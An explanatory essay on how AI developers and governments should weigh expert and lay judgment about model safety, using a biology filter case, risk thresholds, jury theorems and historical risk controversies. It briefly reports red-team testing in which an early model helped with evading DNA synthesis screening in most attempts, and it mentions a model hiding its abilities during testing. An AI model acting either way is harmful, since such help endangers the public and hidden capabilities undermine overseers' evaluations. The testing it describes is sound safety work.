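# Which AI safety questions lay judgment is competent to settle

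## The decisions at stake and the people consulted

Companies and governments that decide how safe an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to be can draw on expert judgment, the view of people with special training or professional experience in the matter, and on lay judgment, the view of people with neither. When the two conflict, the decision-maker has to know which to rely on for which question.

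On June 9, 2026, the US company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a language model more capable than any it had previously made generally available. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model launched with filters that had a weaker model answer when a user raised certain topics, including biology. Anthropic had found in its own tests that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. As Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains, the same ability could help a researcher with a new treatment or give someone building a biological weapon help that they could find nowhere else.

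A filter has trouble telling legitimate biology researchers from people who intend harm, because their work can look alike. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. So Anthropic launched Fable 5 blocked from answering almost all biology queries, which went to a weaker model instead. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users but accepted that because misuse could be catastrophic, and because it judged that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. In August it rewrote the filter's rules, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the filter. In its tests, the number of biology-related requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about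 85%. Fable 5 would now explain a lab result or a symptom, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. By November, Anthropic was inviting biomedical organizations to apply for Mythos, the same underlying model with looser safeguards (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The public and specialists could easily disagree about that filter. A patient with a puzzling blood test wants it narrow, while a biosecurity specialist may want it wide, and may know of routes to harm that the patient has never heard of. The disagreement could also run the other way, with specialists satisfied that the remaining danger is small and members of the public unwilling to accept any of it in exchange for a more useful chatbot.

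### Two decisions: how a model behaves and how much risk to accept

Before a release like this one, people have to write down how the model should behave and decide, separately, how much danger is acceptable.

A model specification is a written statement of how an AI model should behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its version the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behavior. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that the text plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes what the model does. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that Anthropic uses the document to produce artificial training examples and to rank the model's candidate responses, so changing a sentence can change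 the model's conduct in millions of conversations. The constitution's byline lists five named people, "several Claude models, and many other contributors", with thanks to external reviewers. Developers have also begun to consult the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, after which the company changed parts of its Model Spec.

The limit on danger is called a risk threshold. Every release implies one, even if nobody has written it down. For example, a company that deploys a model might in effect be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by following the model's instructions (example from Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

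In practice the two decisions overlap. Azar lists a ban on helping with biological weapons among the constitution's hard constraints, and hardly anyone would object to it. But the ban doesn't specify how closely a question about viruses can relate to weapons before the model should decline it. That depends partly on how much remaining risk is tolerable, which is what a threshold sets.

For now, companies take both decisions. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how it manages catastrophic risk, as voluntary. The company can also amend the policy, and the changes listed in its August *Risk Report* (2026) include an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. However, the policy states that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their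 safety arguments are adequate.

Governments now make some of these decisions too. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Governments can also act on individual models. The US applied export controls to both Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, before they returned to service on July 1, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

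### Risk, and three kinds of threshold

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death. Many people would not regard those two prospects as equally bad, and a regulator doesn't have to either. It can set a separate maximum likelihood for each level of severity, which Koessler and colleagues found to be the more common practice where the harm is death.

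Three kinds of threshold appear in AI policy, and they differ in what they measure:

- A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept.
- A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards.
- A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training above which a model gets extra scrutiny.

Older industries set numerical risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

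AI developers mostly work with capability thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It meets CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of that kind. OpenAI has a comparable pair, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for "High" and "Critical" biological capability.

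Neither CB-1 nor CB-2 includes the probability that anyone will be harmed, which also depends on how many people want to cause harm, whether they can get access to the model, and how well prepared everyone else is. Training compute is an even less direct measure of risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A developer can count those operations easily and forecast the total early in development, but the count is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. Koessler and colleagues therefore treat compute as a first filter and use capability to determine when safeguards are needed. They regard risk as the ideal measure, but its use is limited because current estimates are unreliable.

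Company documents use these terms more loosely. OpenAI's 2023 framework defined its "risk thresholds" by what a model can do, which makes them capability thresholds in the sense used here.

### Who is lay and who is expert

Whether a person counts as lay depends on the question. The general public is lay on nearly every technical matter in AI, but developers and regulators encounter it in several forms. Survey respondents answer from what they already know. Members of a mini-public, a group of citizens usually chosen by lot, learn about an issue and discuss it before giving a view. Users of a product know from experience where it fails them, and people who never use it may still bear its risks. Companies also pay workers to choose between model outputs and to test models for weaknesses, and these workers' choices feed into training. These groups can't simply stand in for one another, since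 even a heavy user of Claude and someone who has never opened it are poor proxies for each other.

"AI expert" is looser still. The phrase covers at least five groups.

Machine learning researchers build and train models. They can explain why one training method yields a more capable system than another, but many have never worked in a laboratory that handles pathogens. Safety researchers study how AI systems misbehave and how to detect it. METR, an outside group that tests Anthropic's models, does this kind of work and has examined how far a model could speed up AI research. Neither background equips a person to judge whether a protocol for growing a virus would work.

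Judging how much a model would help someone cause a catastrophe takes a specialist in the field where the harm would occur. For its *System Card* (2026) on the September models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assembled specialists in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defense. Each worked with the model on a catastrophic scenario and then rated its help from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Of three chemistry experts, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a 0. No expert gave a 4. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold. It had called the same verdict on the June models "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

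Policy researchers study laws, institutions and standards. At the Centre for the Governance of AI, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and shipping to ask how AI companies might set limits. Someone with that background can compare two regulatory schemes without being able to run the tests either would require.

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. They are skilled at putting probabilities on events, but may start with only a well-read person's knowledge of subjects such as virology or neural networks.

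An expert in one of these fields is therefore a layperson in the next. A virologist has no professional basis for judging whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test, and a machine learning researcher has none for judging how hard it is to stabilize an aerosol. Even within a discipline, an expert in one area can be a generalist in another. In one of Anthropic's exercises, five teams had 16 hours to devise a defense against a hypothetical engineered fungus that attacks rice. Each team paired a doctoral-level biologist with an expert in using language models. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged. Even so, the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and seven of the nine participants thought the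 task impossible without the model.

The term "non-expert" needs the same care. Anthropic's panels included non-experts, and for the first time it also gave the weapons-design exercise to its own STEM Fellows. The fellows' plans were only marginally feasible, and even so they found that they had to rely on their subject knowledge to ask the model useful questions. People like these may be new to weapons work, but they are far from a random sample of the public.

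### Three senses of "settle"

Saying that a group should settle a question can mean that it should supply evidence, give advice that the decision-maker must respond to, or make the binding choice.

Supplying evidence is the most modest of these roles. SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, had access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from October 26, 2026, about three weeks before its public release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how testers asked the model for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the outer filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, where previous models under the same conditions had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem to OpenAI, which had to decide what to do about it and supplied a new version that refused every request. Laypeople supply useful evidence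 too, for example when a user tells the company that a filter has blocked a harmless question about cholesterol.

Advice carries more weight when the decision-maker must answer it. The adviser cannot impose a result, but the decision-maker owes a reasoned reply. When US federal agencies make rules, for example, they generally have to publish a proposal, take comments from anyone, and respond to the significant ones, though they remain free to disagree. A company that invites feedback from experts or the public and then decides in private has not taken on that duty.

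A binding choice settles the matter until someone with the power to reopen it does so. Anthropic made one when it launched Fable 5 with biology blocked, and the US government made another with its export controls. Koessler and colleagues describe an arrangement that would divide the power to decide. A company whose model exceeds a risk threshold would have to notify a regulator, and the regulator could veto the release or would have to give permission first.

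Authority is the right to make a binding choice, and a person can hold it without special competence in the subject. When a forensic scientist testifies about how likely two samples are to match, for example, the jurors still decide the verdict, even though they may understand very little of the chemistry.

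## What makes a judgment competent

A person is competent on a question if they are likely enough to answer it well that their answer deserves weight. Competence is separate from authority. It also varies from question to question, so the claim that "the public is incompetent on AI" has no definite meaning unless it specifies the question.

### Knowing better and being in charge

A company's engineers usually understand its model better than anyone outside does. Concluding from this that they should decide whether to release it would be an example of what the philosopher David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. He answered that inference with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan over whether economists should have more political power.

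He meant this as a real question, and in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) he added that it sometimes has a satisfactory answer. Consent is an obvious candidate, since a patient agrees to let the surgeon operate. But most people never consented to their government's political authority, as Estlund notes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, and most of the people an engineered virus could reach haven't agreed to anything an AI company does.

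Estlund's fuller argument concerns epistocracy, or rule by those who know. He takes most seriously John Stuart Mill's version, which would give everyone a vote and the better educated more than one. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund grants Mill that some political decisions are better than others, that some citizens judge them better, and that a good education helps. He still rejects the extra votes because he thinks political power needs a justification that every reasonable person could accept. Even a mistaken objection can block that justification, provided it isn't crazy or vicious.

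Estlund's objection is that graduates might share some flaw that cancels out the benefit of their schooling. Mill's defender could pick a subset of graduates that matches the population by race, class and gender, but a skeptic could still suspect that the subset contains more bigots than average, or has a defect that nobody has thought to measure. The suspicion only has to be reasonable, not proven, and Estlund thinks it is, given how privileged groups have used power in the past. One could suspect AI researchers in the same way. People who choose to build a technology may be keener on it than everyone else, and that enthusiasm could cancel out the benefit of their expertise.

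In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) imagines three juries. One ignores the trial and convicts anyway, another convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and the third convicts a man for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that nobody should enforce these verdicts, even if one happens to be correct. He generalizes this into a competence principle that it is unjust to use force to take away people's life, liberty or property, or seriously damage their prospects, on the basis of an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. He applies the principle to voters and proposes that people should have to pass an exam before voting.

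Brennan says his argument doesn't commit the expert/boss fallacy, because he claims only that incompetent people shouldn't be bosses, not that experts should be. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that reasonable people could object to any voter exam and that an exam would therefore be unjust. But he thinks it would be about as unjust as a minimum voting age, which excludes some well-informed 17-year-olds. Letting everyone vote, in his view, is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries.

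Mulligan replies to Estlund that his objections would also defeat democracy and every other plausible arrangement. Against Brennan, *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* points out that restricting the vote cannot guarantee a competently made decision. That seems right, since people who pass an exam can still vote carelessly months later. *Authority and Expertise* raises the practical difficulty that following an expert helps only if finding the right one and working out what they require is easier than judging the matter oneself. It often isn't easier on contested political questions, and different citizens have reason to trust different experts.

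For AI safety, the most useful part of Brennan's argument is its focus on how people reach a particular decision. It is a strong complaint against any release that the people who approved it did not look at the relevant evidence or did not reason about it sensibly. This standard applies to a company's executives as much as to voters. Even if they meet it, Estlund's question about who made them boss is still open.

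### When a majority is more reliable than its members

A large group can be competent even if its members barely are. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 when this happens. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out, his theorem makes three assumptions:

- The group chooses between two options, one of which is correct.
- Each member votes for the correct option with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half.
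- The votes are statistically independent, so learning that one voter is right gives no information about whether another is.

Under those assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. For a group of *n* it is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

which adds up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half the votes are correct.

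If each of 101 voters has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, the figure is about 99.9%. But if each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority of 101 voters is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure. So the size of a survey is evidence of its accuracy only if there is some reason to think that respondents do better than chance on the question.

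A small group of skilled judges can also be as accurate as a much larger group of less skilled ones. Three specialists who are each right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent, produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. Matching them would take roughly 160 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but they may still have read the same article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classic model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability. Suppose the leader is a news outlet that, like each voter, is right 55% of the time. If each of the 101 voters has a 10% chance of copying the outlet and otherwise judges alone, the majority is right about 74% of the time instead of 84%. If the chance of copying is 30%, the figure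 drops to about 55%, no better than a single voter, because the majority is almost always wrong when the outlet is wrong. Each voter is still right 55% of the time, so testing voters one by one would not reveal the problem.

Adding voters can't correct for misleading evidence that they all share. In a more realistic version of Condorcet's jury theorem, voters do better than chance when the shared evidence points to the right answer and worse than chance when it misleads them. If the evidence points to the right answer in 70% of cases and misleads in the rest, the group's accuracy approaches 70% as more voters join.

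Expert panels have the same weakness. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the members of many expert panels, like jurors in a courtroom, rely on one shared body of evidence. Ten biologists who have read the same test report from a developer may agree on whether a model is dangerous, but all ten can be wrong if the tests were badly designed.

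### Whether anyone is competent on value questions

Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. "Can this model help someone grow a virus?" has one, but "how much risk is worth taking for better medical research?" may not. Some critics deny that moral and political questions of this kind have correct answers. The theorem's defenders reply that it doesn't require timeless moral truths, only a standard that a society has already settled on. Often a question lacks a single correct answer simply because it is ambiguous. "Is the biology filter too strict?" could mean "would most users like it looser?" or "would loosening it do more good than harm?", and those can have different answers.

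In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) recalls two leading British philosophers of the mid-twentieth century who denied that their training gave them any special insight into right and wrong. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgments express attitudes and so can't be true or false, which leaves a moral philosopher with nothing to be an expert about. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the general public lacks.

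Singer had disagreed in a 1972 article, "Moral Experts". In *Writings on an Ethical Life*, he argues that, even without secret information, someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to gather facts and think, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone with neither the training nor the time. Training also helps people notice when their beliefs clash. For example, most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but few condemn someone who declines to save a distant child's life at a similar cost.

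The pond example also shows a limit of this kind of skill. A philosopher can show that two beliefs conflict, but logic alone can't determine which one to give up. As Singer acknowledges, a person can restore consistency by giving up either belief, even if giving up the first means saying that it is fine to let the child drown.

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, distinguishes impure from pure moral deference in Pierson and Gibert's *Sarah McGrath*, an interview for their bioethics podcast. A student who accepts a historian's view of which Nazi was the worst is relying on the historian's knowledge of what each one did, and this impure deference seems sensible. Her example of pure deference, which is stranger, is a man who knows all the facts about factory farming, sees nothing wrong with eating meat, and becomes a vegetarian because his wife told him it was immoral. McGrath thinks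 even this can be reasonable in principle, because she believes that moral questions have right answers and that some people are better placed to find them. The special difficulty with pure deference is identifying those people.

There is evidence against relying too heavily on philosophy training as a credential. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers trolley problems, about whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and a choice between responses to a disease, with the same outcomes described as either lives saved or lives lost. The wording and order of the cases shifted the philosophers' answers substantially, and at least as much as they shifted other academics' answers. Making participants pause and consider different versions of the case didn't reduce these effects.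 Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later work has confirmed the findings on order. However, these are quick reactions to puzzles, and Singer's claim concerns people who study a problem at length.

Most philosophers side with Singer. In a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training contributes to it, though they have a stake in the answer. Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects several standard arguments for skepticism, including the one from disagreement among philosophers, but he still doesn't want the public to defer. He argues that ordinary people already know the basic moral precepts they live by. Even if only philosophers can develop those precepts fully, he thinks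 autonomy and democracy count against others simply adopting the result.

There is a fair case for consulting ethicists on a model specification, because they can find contradictions, separate questions the drafters treated as one, and point out a group whose interests everyone forgot. There is a much weaker case for letting them decide how much a user's privacy matters compared with a stranger's safety, since nobody has shown that they weigh such things more accurately than other people.

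Some people think anyone who has to live with a risk should have a say in it, regardless of how accurate their judgment is. Brennan mentions a political version of this view and objects that a vote also gives each person power over everyone else, and that nobody has a basic right to such power. The objection has some force here, because a person who votes for a looser biology filter accepts danger on their neighbors' behalf. But a company that loosens the filter without asking anyone does the same, so the objection is little reason to leave the decision to the company.

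Having standing to decide a question is different from being accurate about it. The residents of a town may be entitled to refuse a one-in-a-million risk from a chemical plant, but they can't find out by voting whether the risk really is one in a million.

### What experience teaches

Laypeople can also be right about facts when experts are wrong. The best-known example is in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992), which draws on interviews with sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, about the scientific advice they received after the Chernobyl accident.

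In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the hills of Cumbria. Scientists first said the effects would be negligible. On June 20 the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and the scientists said the ban would last about three weeks. The government then extended it indefinitely, and 150 Cumbrian farms were still restricted when Wynne wrote. The scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay soils, which lock caesium in so that plants can't take it up. The hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so it kept passing into the grass and then into the lambs.

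The farmers didn't know the soil chemistry either, but they knew about sheep. To test whether a mineral called bentonite would reduce contamination, scientists spread it on plots of hillside and fenced sheep in on them. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, which is so scarce that, as one farmer put it, the land would "be reduced to a desert in days".

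The farmers' record is more mixed on where the caesium came from. Many suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor fire in 1957 had contaminated much the same hills. The authorities had kept much about that fire secret. Scientists insisted that the ratio of two caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl, but later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from there and the rest from other sources, including the 1957 fire and nuclear weapons tests. The farmers had good reasons to distrust the authorities and were right to doubt such confident assurances. But they had no way to measure isotopes, and those who thought that none of the caesium came from Chernobyl were wrong.

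The sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans reanalyzed the case in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough skill to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is enough command of the field's language to discuss it usefully with the people who do that work. Neither requires a certificate. By this standard the farmers were contributory experts on hill sheep, and calling them "lay" obscured that. Collins and Evans also separate expertise from political rights. A farmer's knowledge of grazing is a reason for scientists to listen to him about grazing, but it doesn't make him or the rest of the public experts in nuclear physics. Their approach therefore sometimes favors more public involvement in a technical decision and sometimes less.

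Chatbots give many people a small area of expertise of this kind. A mother may notice that her son sleeps less since he started talking to a chatbot at night, or that he has finally begun to ask for help with algebra. The developer may have every word of the conversations and still know neither of these things. The mother is competent to report such changes and, with some caution, to judge whether the chatbot is doing her son good. Judging whether chatbots harm teenagers in general takes comparisons across many families, including ones where a teenager began sleeping less without using a chatbot.

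### A test of competence

These cases suggest four things to check before giving weight to someone's answer to a particular question:

- Access to evidence. Has the person seen the things that bear on the answer? The farmers had spent their lives watching sheep on open hills, while the scientists' soil model came from somewhere else.
- Feedback on past errors. Has the person made similar judgments before and found out which were wrong? A farmer who misjudges his grazing finds out within the season. Nobody has had much practice of that kind with AI catastrophes, though records of forecasts on other subjects are a partial substitute.
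- Independence. Did the person work from their own evidence, or does their answer repeat a source that everyone else has used?
- Freedom from conflict of interest. Would the person gain from one answer? McGrath notes that a personal stake can impair moral judgment as well, which is why people in a quarrel sometimes ask a stranger who is being unfair.

The four checks can't be added into a score, because independence and impartiality don't make up for a lack of evidence, whereas an outsider can still check the work of someone with a conflict of interest. A developer's staff, for example, have the best access to their own model and an obvious interest in releasing it. An outsider who only reads the staff's results avoids the conflict but inherits their mistakes. It is better for the outsider to test the model directly, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

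A conflict of interest can also give people a reason to deny what they suspect. Many of the Cumbrian farmers suspected that Sellafield had been contaminating their land for decades, even though they stood to lose if buyers came to believe it. That makes their suspicion harder to dismiss as self-serving. By contrast, the people who bear the risk of a decision usually do have a stake in the answer, which gives them standing but is also a reason to check their factual claims.

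Nobody gets feedback on pure value questions. Someone who puts too little weight on privacy will never see a result that shows the error, even if they are a professor of ethics. The test can still identify someone who has the facts wrong or is paid to reach a conclusion, but it gives no reason to rank the professor's values above a bus driver's.

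## Value questions, empirical questions and mixtures of the two

The simplest way to combine expert and lay judgment is a division of labor, in which experts supply the facts and the public supplies the values. The argument for it runs:

1. A decision about AI safety rests on facts and values.
2. Experts know the facts better than the public does.
3. Nobody has special authority over values.
4. So experts should supply the facts, and the public should supply the values.

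Safety decisions rest on both value questions and empirical questions. Anthropic can count the biology questions that its filter diverts, but it can't determine from the count whether that is too many. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report on how US agencies should handle hazards, gives a starker example. No analysis can show whether a 30% lifetime cancer risk to one person is better or worse than a 15% risk to each of two people. The expected number of cancers is the same, but people can disagree about how the risk should be shared.

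Experts in the right field do know most technical facts better than lay people do. The Cumbrian sheep farmers were one exception, and the National Academies describe others. In East Liverpool, Ohio, a hazardous-waste incinerator was controversial for more than a decade, partly because the official risk studies had left out things its opponents worried about. Analysts eventually added some of them, including the risks of transporting the waste and of starting up and shutting down the plant.

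The claim about values is plausible if it means that no training entitles a person to decide what privacy is worth. But if nobody has special authority over values, the public doesn't either, and a company's board could make these judgments just as well. Giving them to the public requires a further premise, such as that people who will bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it. The National Academies give a reason of this kind, that government should obtain the consent of the governed. Many people would accept that, but they would still have to work out whose consent counts when a company in California releases a model that people can use almost anywhere.

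The argument also assumes that experts can supply facts free of value judgments. Regulators of nuclear power and toxic chemicals argued about that assumption long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Questions of fact that science can't answer

In *Science and Trans-Science*, Weinberg (1972) drew on his experience with nuclear reactors and used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that "can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science".

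One of his examples is the effect of low doses of radiation. Experiments had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. Regulators were interested in a dose of about 150 millirems, close to their yearly limit for the public. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate by half a percent. Detecting so small a change with 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice.

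Another example is the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers traced the chains of failures that could cause one, combined the known failure rates of the parts, and estimated the chance at around one in 10 million per reactor per year. But nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor can fail, and checking the estimate directly would mean running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

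The chance that someone will use a particular AI model to kill thousands of people is trans-scientific for the same reason. It also depends on what a few people decide to do, and Weinberg thought social scientists would always be much worse at predicting one person's behavior than the average behavior of a large group.

Because these are questions of fact, the division of labor assigns them to experts. But Weinberg held that scientists can't answer them definitively, and neither can lawyers, politicians or the public. Scientists' guesses are still better than other people's, because they know a great deal about related questions and can use that knowledge to make the debate more rigorous. But he thought their most important duty was to say where the science stops, and he had seen how reluctant they were to do so. In a bitter dispute over low-level radiation, neither side was willing to say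 that the question couldn't be resolved.

Weinberg used the supersonic airliner, which the US was then debating, to show how a dispute can be divided into separate questions. He considered it settled science that more sunlight causes more skin cancer. Whether the aircraft's exhaust would thin the ozone layer was partly scientific and partly trans-scientific, and he suggested a formal hearing on it in which opposing experts could question each other. The decision whether to build the aircraft was, in his view, political.

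Weinberg also saw costs in involving the public in technical arguments. Public discussion of an unlikely accident can make it seem much more plausible than the engineers who raised it intended. Still, he thought the results had probably been good. American reactors had layers of safety systems, while Soviet engineers, who faced no such debate, had until recently built pressurized-water reactors without containment shells because they considered the relevant accident too unlikely to be credible. He regarded the American emphasis on safety as an advantage and credited public participation to the extent that it was the cause.

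A letter also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, sent to the journal that published his article, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it can't answer yet. The difference matters a lot for AI, where people can go from speculating about a question to measuring the answer within months. For example, whether a model could break into a well-defended network was a matter of opinion until somebody built such a network and tested a model on it.

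### Separating the assessment of risk from its management

In the 1970s, US agencies began regulating many chemicals suspected of causing cancer, often with little direct evidence. Their decisions on substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde were bitterly controversial, and some critics wanted to take the scientific work away from the agencies that wrote the rules. Congress asked for a study of this idea, which led to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983).

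The Council distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment uses the available facts to work out how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. Risk management weighs the possible responses and chooses one, considering the assessment as well as engineering, economic, social and political concerns. An assessor asks whether a chemical causes a disease, how the probability of the disease changes with the dose, and how much of the chemical people encounter, then combines the answers to describe the overall risk. For an AI model, the equivalent questions would be whether it can help an attacker, how much difference its help makes, and how many would-be attackers could get access to it.

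The Council recognized that assessment involves policy choices, so this division of labor doesn't cleanly separate facts from values. Suppose researchers have given rats very large doses of a chemical, and an assessor has to estimate the effect of tiny doses on people. Several formulas may fit the rat data but give very different answers at low doses. The Council called choices like this "risk assessment policy". It recommended that agencies adopt common guidelines in advance for making these choices, and explain in each written assessment the choices behind it.

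The National Research Council also rejected the proposal for a separate scientific organization. The Council thought the main problem was a shortage of data, which moving the assessors wouldn't fix. Separation would also make it harder for the assessors to talk to the people who needed their results. So the Council wanted a clear conceptual distinction between assessment and management, with the same agency responsible for both.

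The National Academies, for which the Council does much of its work, went further in 1996 with *Understanding Risk*. The report criticized the practice of finishing the science and then summarizing it for decision-makers, because the scientists may have spent years on a question that doesn't affect the decision. It recommended that affected people help choose the questions at the start, and that analysis and discussion alternate, with each informing the other.

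Nuclear waste was one of their examples. The US government had spent billions of dollars studying whether radioactive material might leak from proposed underground repositories, most recently at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The studies persuaded many technical specialists that the site could be acceptable, but most Nevadans remained unconvinced. Some opponents had other concerns, such as whether it was fair to send the waste to a region that had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the country's nuclear test site. The government also had not made a convincing case that it needed a permanent repository yet, since regulators considered surface storage safe for decades. Better leakage estimates could not have answered either objection.

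AI developers can also study one risk carefully while neglecting another that matters to the public. A company may test thoroughly whether its model helps people build weapons and publish every result, but those results won't tell a mother how the chatbot affects her son's sleep. Even without research training, she can point out that nobody has studied that question.

The National Academies thought standard procedures were often enough for routine decisions, such as renewing a factory's permit to discharge pollutants, but that new or highly controversial risks needed longer consultation.

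### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, raises a separate objection to the division of labor, which applies even when scientists are working on the right question. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis completely certain. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

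Philosophers now call this inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim. Rudner pointed out that conventional standards of proof don't avoid the problem. A researcher who tests at the 5% level accepts a certain rate of false positives, and the data don't establish that 5% is the right rate. Rudner also wondered how low a probability of an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before they detonated the first atomic bomb, and whether they had thought about the question that way.

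With some simplification, we can calculate how the required strength of evidence depends on the costs of error. Suppose a company must either release a model or hold it back, and that the probability that the model is dangerous is *p*. Holding back a safe model is a false alarm, which costs *C*<sub>1</sub>. Releasing a dangerous one is a miss, which costs *C*<sub>2</sub>. The expected cost of holding is then (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>1</sub>, and the expected cost of releasing is *pC*<sub>2</sub>. Releasing has the lower expected cost if

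$$p < \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should treat the model as safe only if *p* is below 1%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the limit is 10%. Suppose the company's experts put *p* at 4%. Someone who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad should want to hold the model, and someone who thinks it is nine times as bad should want to release it, even though they agree about the facts. At 4%, the answer changes when a miss is 24 times as bad as a false alarm, and no laboratory test can show whether a miss is better or worse than that.

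How many patients a delay would harm and how many people an attack would kill are factual questions for specialists. How much each of these harms should count, and whether it matters that they would fall on different people, are value questions.

The example also shows why a vote to hold or release is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose Ana and Ben both vote to hold. Ana weighs the errors at 1 to 9 but thinks the probability of danger is 20%. Ben accepts the 4% estimate and weighs the errors at 1 to 99. If new tests convince both of them that the probability is 2%, only Ana should change her vote. If the company polls them only on whether to release the model, it can't tell their reasons apart, so it won't know whether to do more tests or reconsider how much risk it is taking.

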